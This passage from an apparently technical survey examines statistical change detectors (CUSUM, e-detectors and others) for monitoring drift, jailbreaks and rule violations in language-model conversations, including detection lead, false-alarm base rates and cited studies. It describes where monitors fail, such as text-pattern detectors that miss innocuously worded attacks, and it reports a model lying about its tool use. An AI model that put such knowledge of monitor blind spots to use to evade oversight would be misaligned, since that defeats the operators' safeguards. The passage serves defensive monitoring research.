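An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is the simplest alternative. It smooths the readings with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$E_t=\lambda z_t+(1-\lambda)E_{t-1},$$

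and raises an alarm when $E_t$ crosses a threshold. With $\lambda=0.2$, the latest turn has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. On the ten invented scores, $E_t$ ends at 0.94, which is 2.8 times its own long-run spread. Small values of $\lambda$ suit small shifts, as small values of $k$ do. An EWMA has no reset, so a run of low readings leaves it below zero and later drift must first make up the difference. Its standard thresholds assume independent readings with a known mean and spread, and it lacks the exact optimality that Moustakides proved for CUSUM.

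The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for all possible starting turns, where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

$$R_t=(R_{t-1}+1)\,\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)},\qquad R_0=0.$$

In betting terms, the monitor stakes 1 at every turn and keeps betting whatever its earlier stakes are now worth. The bets are fair in a benign conversation, so after $t$ turns the total is worth $t$ on average, the same as the amount staked. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 400. The average amount staked by then equals the average total, which is at least 400. Since the monitor stakes 1 per turn, the average run length is at least 400 turns.

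The same reasoning limits false alarms in a short conversation. If betting stops at the alarm or at turn 20, whichever comes first, the total stake is at most 20. Each benign conversation with an alarm accounts for at least 400, so at most 20/400, or 5%, of benign conversations can have an alarm.

Both limits also apply to CUSUM, because its largest stake can't exceed the sum of all the stakes, but they are loose. With $k=0.5$ and $h=4$, the threshold in betting terms is $e^4$, or 55. That guarantees a run length of 55 turns, whereas Siegmund's approximation gives 338. An operator who wanted a guarantee of 338 turns would need $h=5.8$ and would wait 12 turns instead of 8 to detect a one-spread shift. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) note in *E-detectors* that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule's detection speed is not exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion but has strong asymptotic guarantees.

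Shin and colleagues generalise the betting argument to cases where nobody can write down $f_0$ and $f_1$. An e-detector is a running quantity $M_t$ that starts at zero, is never negative, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

in benign data, for every rule $\tau$ that decides when to stop without looking ahead. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is an example, and any bet that doesn't gain on average in benign data can replace the likelihood ratio. For a risk score between 0 and 1 whose benign average is at most $m$, one such bet multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda(x_t-m)$, where $\lambda$ is now the size of the bet. With $m=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, a score of 0.6 doubles the stake and a score of 0 reduces it to 0.8. Eight scores of 0.6 at the start of a conversation would take the total to 510, past a threshold of 400.

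This does not require the readings to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. But the limit $m$ must hold for every benign customer at every turn, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. A customer whose way of writing keeps the risk score at 0.3 violates the limit at every turn, even if the average over all customers is 0.1. The operator can raise $m$ to cover such customers, but the monitor will then be slower to detect drift in everyone else.

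*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors also limit the probability of a false alarm before a conversation ends, which controlling the average run length alone does not do. With a threshold of $b$, that probability is at most the average conversation length divided by $b$, even when the length depends on how the conversation goes. If half of the shop's benign conversations last 5 turns and half last 20, the average is 12.5 turns, so a threshold of 400 allows at most 12.5/400, or 3.1%, of them to raise an alarm.

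Ramdas also proves the converse, that every alarm rule satisfying this limit for all stopping rules is equivalent to putting a threshold on some e-detector. An operator who wants that guarantee can therefore consider only e-detectors without excluding any rule that provides it. The theorem doesn't help the operator find a good e-detector, because the one in the proof jumps from 0 to $b$ when the given rule raises its alarm.

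| Method | How it combines turns | What it needs to know | What it guarantees if that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA | weighted average of all turns | benign mean and spread, independent readings | a calculated run length |
| CUSUM | evidence since the most suspicious starting turn | benign and drifted distributions, independent readings | shortest worst-case delay for its run length |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | evidence summed over all starting turns | benign and drifted distributions | run length of at least $b$, and at most $t/b$ false alarms by turn $t$ |
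| E-detector | bets combined over all starting turns | a bet that doesn't gain on average in any benign conversation | the same limits as Shiryaev–Roberts |

In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove the need to specify in advance which distributions are benign. Their detector raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against every distribution in a broad class that could have applied from the first turn onwards. It can't detect drift that is already present at the first turn, because the conversation then looks like a stable one with a different normal level. They also give a version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the conversation runs. Its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the turn at which the change occurs.

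*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares a betting monitor with older methods on the related problem of detecting when a language model that grades other models' answers has changed. The signal is the gap between the grader's scores and human scores on a fixed set of items. Repeating an ordinary z-test at the 5% level after every new reading produced false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit after careful calibration but detected a real shift towards more lenient grading only 8% of the time. The betting monitor needed no calibration streams and, in its main configuration, detected a change of model version in all 60 runs. However, Li could compute the exact normal gap by having the original grader score every item beforehand. A dialogue monitor can't do this because a support conversation contains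 no fixed items, so the operator has to estimate the benign limit $m$ from other customers' conversations.

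## How much drift is missed, and how late alarms come

A monitor can keep its false-alarm rate on target and still be of little use, either because it misses most drift or because its alarm comes after the assistant has promised the refund. Missed drift is the share of conversations with real drift that raise no alarm, which is one minus the detection rate. Detection delay counts the drifted turns up to and including the alarm, whereas detection lead counts back from the violation. If the violation comes at turn $c$ and the first alarm at turn $t_{\mathrm{det}}$,

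$$\text{Lead}=c-t_{\mathrm{det}}.$$

A positive lead is warning time, and a negative lead means that the alarm came after the violation.

The ten-turn CUSUM example, in which drift began at turn 5, gives values for all three. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule at turn 9 and the conversation ends at turn 10.

| Threshold $h$ | First alarm | Delay | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | turn 2 | none (before drift) | 7 |
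| 1 | turn 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | turn 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | turn 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | turn 10 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | no alarm | missed | missed |

Within one conversation, raising the threshold can only postpone the first alarm or remove it, so the delay grows and the lead shrinks. The longest lead in the table comes from a false alarm, so a lead is not very informative without a false-alarm rate.

A lead of zero is enough if the monitor scores the user's message before the model replies. A monitor that needs the reply can get the same effect by holding it back. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a text-based jailbreak monitor, keeping each reply in a private buffer until the check is complete. A longer lead also has a drawback if the alarm ends the conversation. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for halting jailbreaks, treats the last acceptable turn as the ideal stopping point and any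 earlier stop as overly conservative.

Averages over many conversations are harder to interpret, because the set of detected conversations changes with the threshold. Itkin measured the best hallucination detector, a recurrent network with CUSUM, at three false-alarm budgets:

| Tokens between false alarms | Hallucinations caught | Average delay among those caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 9.0 tokens |
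| 100 | 24% | 11.5 tokens |
| 200 | 32% | 13.3 tokens |

The stricter thresholds caught more hallucinations, probably because a loose threshold often raises its first alarm before the hallucination starts, and only the first alarm counts. When Itkin included the misses, counting each as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, the average delay at the middle budget was 56 to 66 tokens, depending on the detector.

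Alarms raised before an attack begins can also inflate a detection rate. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitored the hidden states of AI agents while an attacker inserted harmful instructions into otherwise ordinary tasks. One version of their monitor flagged 4 of 40 attacked runs of Qwen3-32B, a nominal detection rate of 10%, but all four flags came before the attacker's first instruction.

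### About one turn of warning

*SafeDream* (April 2026), by Bo Yan and colleagues, is the system closest to a CUSUM monitor on an internal per-turn statistic. Before each reply, it reads the hidden state at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a small network converts that state to a risk score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its CUSUM adds up the log-odds of this score, $\log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, minus their average in benign conversations.

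Converting risk scores to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale. Scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0, 2.2 and 4.6, and the system caps values at 13.8. One turn with a near-certain score can therefore add as much as six turns at 0.9, so an alarm doesn't always reflect evidence from several turns.

When the total is fairly high but still below the threshold, a look-ahead module simulates eight three-turn continuations with user messages drawn from attacks and eight with messages drawn from benign conversations. If the attack continuations end with a much higher average total than the benign ones, the system raises the alarm early.

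Yan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks: XGuard-Train, with 30,695 conversations of about five turns; SafeDialBench, with about 4,000 in two languages; and SafeMTData, with about 1,700 of nearly nine turns. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a benign conversation of similar length on the same topic, so that the system could not identify attacks by topic alone. They defined the violation as the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful.

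The baselines were five classifiers that judge each turn separately and three methods that retrain the model to resist attacks. For the retrained models, the first refusal counted as the alarm. Of these, the table includes TARS, which had the longest lead on all three collections.

| Collection | *SafeDream*: lead, false alarms | TARS: lead, false alarms | Per-turn classifiers: lead, false alarms |
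|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns, 7.9% | 0.38 turns, 5.9% | −0.59 to −0.07 turns, 15% to 22% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns, 6.6% | 0.55 turns, 5.7% | −0.89 to −0.18 turns, 12% to 18% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns, 8.0% | 0.31 turns, 4.2% | −0.68 to −0.35 turns, 14% to 24% |

The per-turn classifiers warned later even though they raised more false alarms, so a stricter threshold can't explain their delay. But at least one of them, WildGuard, judged the model's reply, so it had little chance of warning before a harmful reply existed. TARS raised fewer false alarms than *SafeDream*, and Yan and colleagues did not compare the two at the same false-alarm rate. Some of *SafeDream*'s extra lead may therefore come from a looser threshold.

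The lead also depends on where the violation is placed. The average alarm on XGuard-Train comes 1.53 turns after the violation if one classifier's vote is enough to mark it, and 1.54 turns before if all three must agree. *SafeDream* was ahead of the baselines under every definition, but changing the definition moved its lead by three turns, far more than its advantage of about 0.7 turns over TARS. The system also missed 11% of the XGuard-Train attacks, and the formula for the average lead assigns no value to a miss.

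Yan and colleagues then removed one component at a time:

| Version, on XGuard-Train | Lead | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 turns | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without look-ahead | 0.53 turns | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 turns | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Look-ahead with attack continuations only | 1.01 turns | 86.2% | 25.6% |

The look-ahead module supplied about half of the lead. CUSUM, which Yan and colleagues call essential for suppressing false alarms, reduced them but also shortened the lead. Raising the threshold of a monitor without CUSUM would have the same two effects. To find out whether adding up the scores improved the trade-off between lead and false alarms or only acted like a higher threshold, the monitors with and without CUSUM would have to be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

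The row without look-ahead is hard to explain because, under the published alarm rule, the look-ahead module can only add alarms, yet removing it raised false alarms from 7.9% to 10.2%. That version must have differed in some other way, perhaps through retraining or a new threshold. It is also unclear how much a single turn reveals. A version that Yan and colleagues describe as reduced to single-turn classification still caught 83% of attacks, with 9.8% false alarms. But in a separate test, a network that processed each turn independently had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than chance.

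### Wrong answers that look stable

Five-turn attacks leave little time for slow drift. Ali Şenol studied 100-turn dialogues in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026), measuring output quality rather than internal states. In each dialogue, the user reports events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asks a question about the current state at every turn. A program computes the exact answer, so accuracy is known throughout.

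Şenol ran three models through 30 dialogues each. Twelve of these were stationary, meaning the questions stayed equally difficult, and 18 had scheduled changes in difficulty. Each model went through every dialogue once with the full history in its context and once with a correct summary of the current state instead.

| Model | Accuracy, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with the summary |
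|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, even in dialogues where the questions never became harder. The measures that an operator could compute without knowing the right answers hardly reacted. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data for all of them, the averages were:

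| Measure | What it compares | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the answer with the correct one | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | repeated answers with one another | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | each reasoning step with the next | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | the wording of repeated replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |

None of the last three measures compares the reply with the facts. If the model records 30 crates at turn 7 when 40 arrived, it can reason from that number without contradicting itself and give the same wrong total each time Şenol samples a reply. Its earlier mistakes remain in the context and make later replies more alike, which would explain why stability rose. An alarm triggered by a fall in stability can't detect this failure. An alarm triggered by any change might go off, but the direction of the change doesn't show whether the answers are right.

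Şenol also tested whether standard change detectors detected the scheduled changes. The detectors monitored the average of each measure over the last 20 turns. The threshold was as sensitive as possible without raising an alarm in more than 5% of stationary dialogues. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of the change.

This calibration mostly failed with the full history, because the stationary dialogues meant to define normal behaviour were collapsing too. Most configurations had no threshold on accuracy that met the 5% target. The other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

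The dialogues with a correct summary had no such collapse, but detection was still weak. Şenol developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. CUSUM on average accuracy detected 6 of 18 changing dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A coherence rule flagged 11 of 18 for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues, respectively.

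Part of the weakness came from the monitor's design. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then skipped the next 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unsmoothed values, with the first 30 turns as the reference period. Applied to accuracy, it detected the change in 13 to 15 of the 18 changing dialogues per model. The threshold, which had produced no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stationary dialogues, produced three in Llama's.

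An operator would have to rely on coherence, because measuring accuracy requires the right answers. The same CUSUM on coherence detected only 5 to 8 of the 18. Across the three models, both measures raised an alarm in 14 dialogues, and the coherence alarm came first in four of them.

### The smallest drop one conversation can reveal

Even a monitor with access to the correctness of each answer would have trouble detecting drift in a single conversation. Şenol derives a limit for an alarm on average accuracy when accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_0-\delta$. The alarm's window covers $W$ turns from each of $m$ dialogues, giving $n=mW$ answers, each right or wrong. If the answers are independent, their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma_0/\sqrt n$ before the change and $\sigma_1/\sqrt n$ after it, where $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $p$ is the accuracy at that time.

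1. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold must lie 1.645 spreads below normal, at $p_0-1.645\,\sigma_0/\sqrt n$.
2. To detect the change 80% of the time, the new average accuracy must lie at least 0.84 of its own spreads below that threshold.
3. The drop must cover both distances:

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1.645\,\sigma_0+0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

With a normal accuracy of 0.8 and a 20-turn window, the threshold for one dialogue is 0.65, and accuracy has to fall to 0.56 before the monitor detects it 80% of the time. That is a drop of 0.24. The calculation covers one look at one full window. A monitor that checks at every turn from 34 to 100 looks 67 times, and splitting the 5% among those looks makes each one stricter. Şenol also simulated the detectors themselves, with 33 turns to react:

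| Dialogues pooled | Smallest drop, one look | Smallest drop, 67 looks | Smallest drop in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a single dialogue was too short to reveal most of them. The same reasoning applies to an internal statistic. If a z-score's standard deviation stays the same, the smallest shift that a single look can detect is $2.49/\sqrt{mW}$ standard deviations, which is 0.56 for one conversation and 0.13 for 18.

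Pooling helps when the same change affects many conversations at about the same turn. If the furniture shop's assistant tends to lose track of its instructions after turn 10, the average over 18 conversations will show the problem much sooner than any one of them. An average over all current conversations could also reveal a faulty edit to the system prompt. Pooling doesn't help catch the one conversation in which the assistant promises a refund. If accuracy falls by 0.5 in one of 18 pooled conversations, the average falls by less than 0.03, which is below the limit. A pooled alarm also doesn't identify which conversation caused it.

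Şenol's pooling result is promising but based on few dialogues. A CUSUM on accuracy averaged over six dialogues detected all three kinds of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. There were only enough stationary dialogues for two groups of six per model, and one of Gemma's groups raised a false alarm. Even with no false alarms in two groups, the true rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence.

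### Why an average can't exceed its highest turn

Pooling averages over conversations at the same turn. An average over the turns of one conversation may seem a natural way to score it, but Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out a problem. If $s_{\max}$ is the highest turn score and the weights $w_i$ are positive, then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}\ \le\ \frac{\sum_i w_i s_{\max}}{\sum_i w_i}=s_{\max}.$$

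Twenty turns that each score 0.5 have an average of 0.5, the same as a single such turn. If the alarm threshold for the average is 0.7, the conversation never triggers an alarm, however long the suspicious behaviour continues at that level.

This is a problem only if the average has to cross a threshold meant for single turns. The average of 20 independent benign turns varies much less than a single turn, so its threshold can lie much closer to the benign mean. Şenol's window averages and the EWMA both have thresholds set this way.

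Corll's alternative is for a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and can block requests. The signal is text. The proxy searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as attempts to give the model a new role, and adds up the weights of the categories it finds. The conversation's score is

$$\text{highest turn score}+0.45\times\text{share of turns with a match}+\text{bonuses},$$

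where the bonuses reward several categories, rising scores and repeated requests. Four turns at 0.5 now score 0.95 and raise an alarm at 0.7. A single match of 0.3 in four turns scores 0.41 and does not.

The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations. The false-alarm rate is the stronger result, because nearly all the benign conversations were real chats. Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences in the detector's own categories, so the detection rate mainly shows that the formula combines matches as intended. The formula caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, where the attackers use innocuous wording.

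The weight of 0.45 also depends on these particular scores. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77% to 90%, because attacks with a match of 0.3 at every turn then scored exactly 0.7, enough to raise an alarm. Corll attributes 39 of the 54 misses to attacks of this kind, but that can't be right, because with a weight of 0.45 they would score 0.75 and raise an alarm.

The formula only partly solves the problem it was meant to address. The share of turns with a match is itself an average, so two matching turns out of two score the same as twenty out of twenty. Harmless opening turns also lower the share, which Corll reports caused 15 misses. A CUSUM avoids both problems because its total keeps growing while the evidence continues, and harmless early turns leave it near zero.

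### Sums that contain only the latest turn

Wang and colleagues' monitor appears to provide strong evidence for adding up drift across turns. It measures how far each new message or tool result moves the hidden state along a direction $u$ associated with unsafe behaviour, then sums these movements from the start without CUSUM's reset. On ASEval, a benchmark where about a quarter of the inputs in an attacked run carry harmful instructions, the sum at first caught only 7% to 40% of attacks across six models.

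Benign drift hid the attack, because ordinary steps did not average zero along $u$ and so accumulated. In one diagnostic run with Qwen3-32B, benign steps averaged −28, and the running total peaked at the opening message in all 40 attacked runs. Wang and colleagues removed from $u$ the average benign step and the main directions in which benign steps vary. This raised detection to between 60% and 85%, with no false alarms on the benign test runs. Much of what they removed reflected the position in the conversation and whether the input came from a user or a tool. Using a separate baseline for each turn number has a similar effect, since it removes a shared trend.

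However, this sum is not an accumulation of evidence in CUSUM's sense. Each step is the difference between two successive hidden states, so everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t}(h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u.$$

The total depends only on the latest hidden state and the one after the system prompt. It is a single-turn projection with a fixed starting point, so random variation between turns doesn't average out as the conversation gets longer. The improvement therefore shows that the latest hidden state already reflects earlier turns and that a good baseline makes this detectable, but not that adding up separate scores beats a single-turn threshold.

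On MT-AgentRisk, where every turn contributes to the attack, the same monitor caught all attacks with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. Those attacks averaged only 3.2 turns, so the monitor can catch attacks even in short conversations if the statistic shifts far enough.

### How many drifted turns a monitor needs

When the shift is smaller, the number of drifted turns limits what any rule can detect. The best conceivable test would know in advance when drift starts and how large it is. With a per-conversation false-alarm rate of 5% and independent, normally distributed readings, it would detect a shift of $\delta$ spreads that lasts $r$ turns with probability

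$$\Phi(\delta\sqrt r-1.645).$$

The table compares this upper limit with a threshold on single turns that has the same false-alarm rate over 20 turns:

| Drifted turns | Shift of 1, single-turn threshold | Shift of 1, upper limit | Shift of 2, single-turn threshold | Shift of 2, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 26% | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 10% | 53% | 51% | 97% |
| 6 | 20% | 79% | 76% | over 99% |
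| 10 | 31% | 94% | 91% | over 99% |

A CUSUM can't reach the upper limit on detection because it isn't given the turn when drift started. It can improve most on a single-turn threshold for shifts of about one spread that last six turns or more, since the threshold misses most of these. For a shift of half a spread, the conversation is too short for any rule to detect more than 48% of cases, even with ten drifted turns.

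An alarm that has to come before the violation can use only the drifted turns up to that point. A five-turn jailbreak has at most four earlier turns, so a lead of about one turn is respectable. The small number of turns also explains why Yan and colleagues needed a look-ahead module to achieve that lead.

More turns don't help if the statistic doesn't respond to the violation. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found that a CUSUM on per-turn harmfulness scores caught only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks, because the scores did not rise. On SafeMTData, Corll's text patterns detected none of the attacks, while the risk scores that Yan and colleagues computed from hidden states gave about a turn of warning.

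Signals based on hidden states also miss some drift. Wang and colleagues found that their signal responded strongly to an attacker's instructions but only weakly when an agent took an unsafe action without one, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models. The furniture shop's refund promise is closer to the second case, since the customer asks an ordinary question and the assistant makes the mistake.

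As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply CUSUM to attention on the system prompt turn by turn. The closest studies use other signals or other units. Alshaalan and Rodrigues add up token entropy within a single prompt, Xu and colleagues add up evidence from answer entropy over reasoning steps, and Yan and colleagues use risk scores from hidden states. An operator who wants to use attention would have to measure, on labelled conversations, how many spreads the attention share moves before a violation, after correction for length, and how many turns it stays there. If it moves by one spread for six turns, a CUSUM is worth building. If attention is the same whether the model keeps or breaks the rule, as Rana found for one-line instructions, no threshold on it will help.

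## Rare violations and the value of an alarm

A monitor can catch most violations in time and still raise mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose the furniture shop belongs to a large chain whose assistants hold a million conversations, and 1 in 1,000 of them contains a violation. With a detection rate of 80% and a per-conversation false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises correct alarms in 800 of the 1,000 conversations with a violation and false alarms in 9,990 of the other 999,000. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 800/10,790, or 7.4%.

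### Bayes' rule for alarms

Let $\beta$ be the base rate (the share of conversations that contain a violation), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The same count then gives Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\beta d}{\beta d+(1-\beta)f}.$$

If only 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a violation, the same monitor raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, and precision falls to 0.8%. The reason is clearer in odds. The ratio of correct to false alarms is

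$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{d}{f},$$

so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by $d/f$, which is 80 here. Odds of 1 to 999 become 80 to 999, a large change that still leaves a violation unlikely.

Solving for $f$ gives the false-alarm rate that a chosen precision $P$ requires:

$$f=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot d\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With a detection rate of 80%, this works out as follows:

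| Base rate | 10% precision | 50% precision | 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.3% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.72% | 0.080% | 0.0089% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.072% | 0.0080% | 0.00089% |

Guaranteeing such low false-alarm rates takes a lot of data. Under the 95%-confidence rule for calibration, a rate of 0.08% needs about 3,700 independent benign conversations, and a rate of 0.0089% needs about 34,000. A high AUROC can't replace this data, since Gao's detectors had high AUROCs but only modest detection at much looser thresholds.

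The base rate and the false-alarm rate must also use the same unit. If the monitor's 1% false-alarm rate is per turn and the turns are independent, 18% of benign 20-turn conversations raise an alarm. Precision per conversation is then 0.4%, not 7.4%.

### Axelsson's argument from intrusion detection

Computer security met this problem long before language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that watches a computer network for break-ins. The argument has four premises:

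1. A small installation with a couple of dozen users writes about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day.
2. It suffers about two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.
3. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles every alarm.
4. If half of the alarms are false, the officer will stop taking them seriously.

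By Bayes' rule, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 67%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, its precision would be about 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of only about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

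Most detectors with published results had false-alarm rates above the required level. The rates for anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, were at least ten times too high, though these results all came from one study. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the required rate. A drift monitor is a type of anomaly detector, since it also compares behaviour with a baseline.

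Axelsson acknowledges that the first two premises are plausible guesses for an imaginary installation, and that the evidence for the fourth came from operators of power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had run such experiments on security staff. Axelsson also acknowledges that the choice of unit is somewhat arbitrary. The calculation treats ten audit records as one event, but an intruder who impersonates a legitimate user for weeks would leave traces in far more records, so the base rate per record would be higher.

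The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so most of the replies concern what happens after an alarm. The third and fourth premises assume that every alarm goes to a person. Schirmer and colleagues list human review as only one possible response, along with halting the model and passing the output to a stronger checker. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Many more false alarms are acceptable when the response is mild, such as reminding the model of its instructions, than when it ends the conversation. In some deployments violations are common, so the second premise is wrong there.

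### How often violations occur in real conversations

Measured base rates became available in 2025 and 2026, but they measure different things. The rates closest to violations in the sense used here come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model graded replies in ChatGPT traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The figures below are per assistant turn for GPT-5.4 Thinking and exclude business customers and conversations with attached files.

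Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, and counted those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency. These signs describe the user's state and may appear even when the model responds well.

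| Source | What it counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | fabricated facts | assistant turns | 0.32% |
| Williams and colleagues | disallowed sexual content | assistant turns | 0.11% |
| Williams and colleagues | disallowed self-harm content | assistant turns | 0.0037% |
| Sharma and colleagues | severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | conversations | 0.076% |
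| Sharma and colleagues | signs that such distortion took place | conversations | 0.048% |
| OpenAI | possible signs of psychosis or mania | users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | possible signs of psychosis or mania | messages | 0.01% |

The last two rows differ only in whether they count users or messages. The condition is seven times as common among weekly users as among messages, presumably because most messages from an affected user show no sign of it. OpenAI's figures for suicidal intent, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are harder to compare because the message count includes implicit indicators, while the user count includes only explicit ones.

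As with false alarms, a rate per turn gives only a range for the share of conversations affected. If 0.11% of turns contain disallowed sexual content and every conversation has 20 turns, between 0.11% and 2.2% of conversations contain some.

The definition matters even more. Anthropic's summary of the Claude.ai study gives separate rates for three levels of potential reality distortion. At the mild level, the assistant might leave a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and at the severe level it might confirm a delusion. Suppose a monitor has 80% detection and 1% false alarms whichever levels count as violations:

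| What counts as a violation | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| severe only (1 in 1,300) | 0.08% | 6% |
| severe or moderate (moderate: 1 in 245) | 0.49% | 28% |
| severe, moderate or mild (mild: 1 in 60) | 2.2% | 64% |

A real monitor would probably detect mild cases less often, so the gain from a broad definition would be smaller than this. But a precision figure is hard to interpret until the operator defines what the monitor is supposed to catch.

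The topic of conversation has a similar effect. Conversations about software development almost never had moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8% according to Sharma and colleagues and 9.5% according to Anthropic's summary. At either rate, the same monitor would have a precision of almost 90%, so Axelsson's pessimism doesn't apply to a relationship-advice service that monitors for these distortions. This again assumes a false alarm rate of 1%, which may be optimistic where harmless conversations closely resemble harmful ones.

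All these rates depend on automated graders, which raise false alarms of their own. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a grader has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of cases it flags is $a=\beta d+(1-\beta)f$, so the true base rate is

$$\beta=\frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

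A grader with 80% detection and 0.1% false alarms would flag 0.108% of turns if the true violation rate were 0.01%, almost eleven times the true rate. The correction works only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate $f$ precisely, since a small error in $f$ can exceed the whole base rate. A very low measured rate limits the problem. If a grader flags 3.7 turns in 100,000, its false-alarm rate can't be much above 3.7 in 100,000.

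Base rates also change. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model lied about its use of tools, and the rate rose from 65 turns per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 for GPT-5.4. For the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. An alarm's precision therefore changes even when its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

None of these studies measured how often an assistant breaks an operator's own rule, such as the ban on promising refunds. A shop that hasn't launched its assistant could try estimating that rate from public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with real ChatGPT traffic. In 95% of cases the predicted rate was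 within a factor of 11 of the real one. If the shop's estimate were 1 in 1,000, an error of up to that size in either direction would put the example monitor's precision anywhere from 0.7% to 47%, so the shop would still need to read its own conversations.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Whether 7.4% precision is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the extra loss when the monitor misses a violation it could have caught. At threshold $\theta$, the expected cost per conversation is

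$$(1-\beta)\,f(\theta)\,C_F+\beta\,\bigl(1-d(\theta)\bigr)\,C_M.$$

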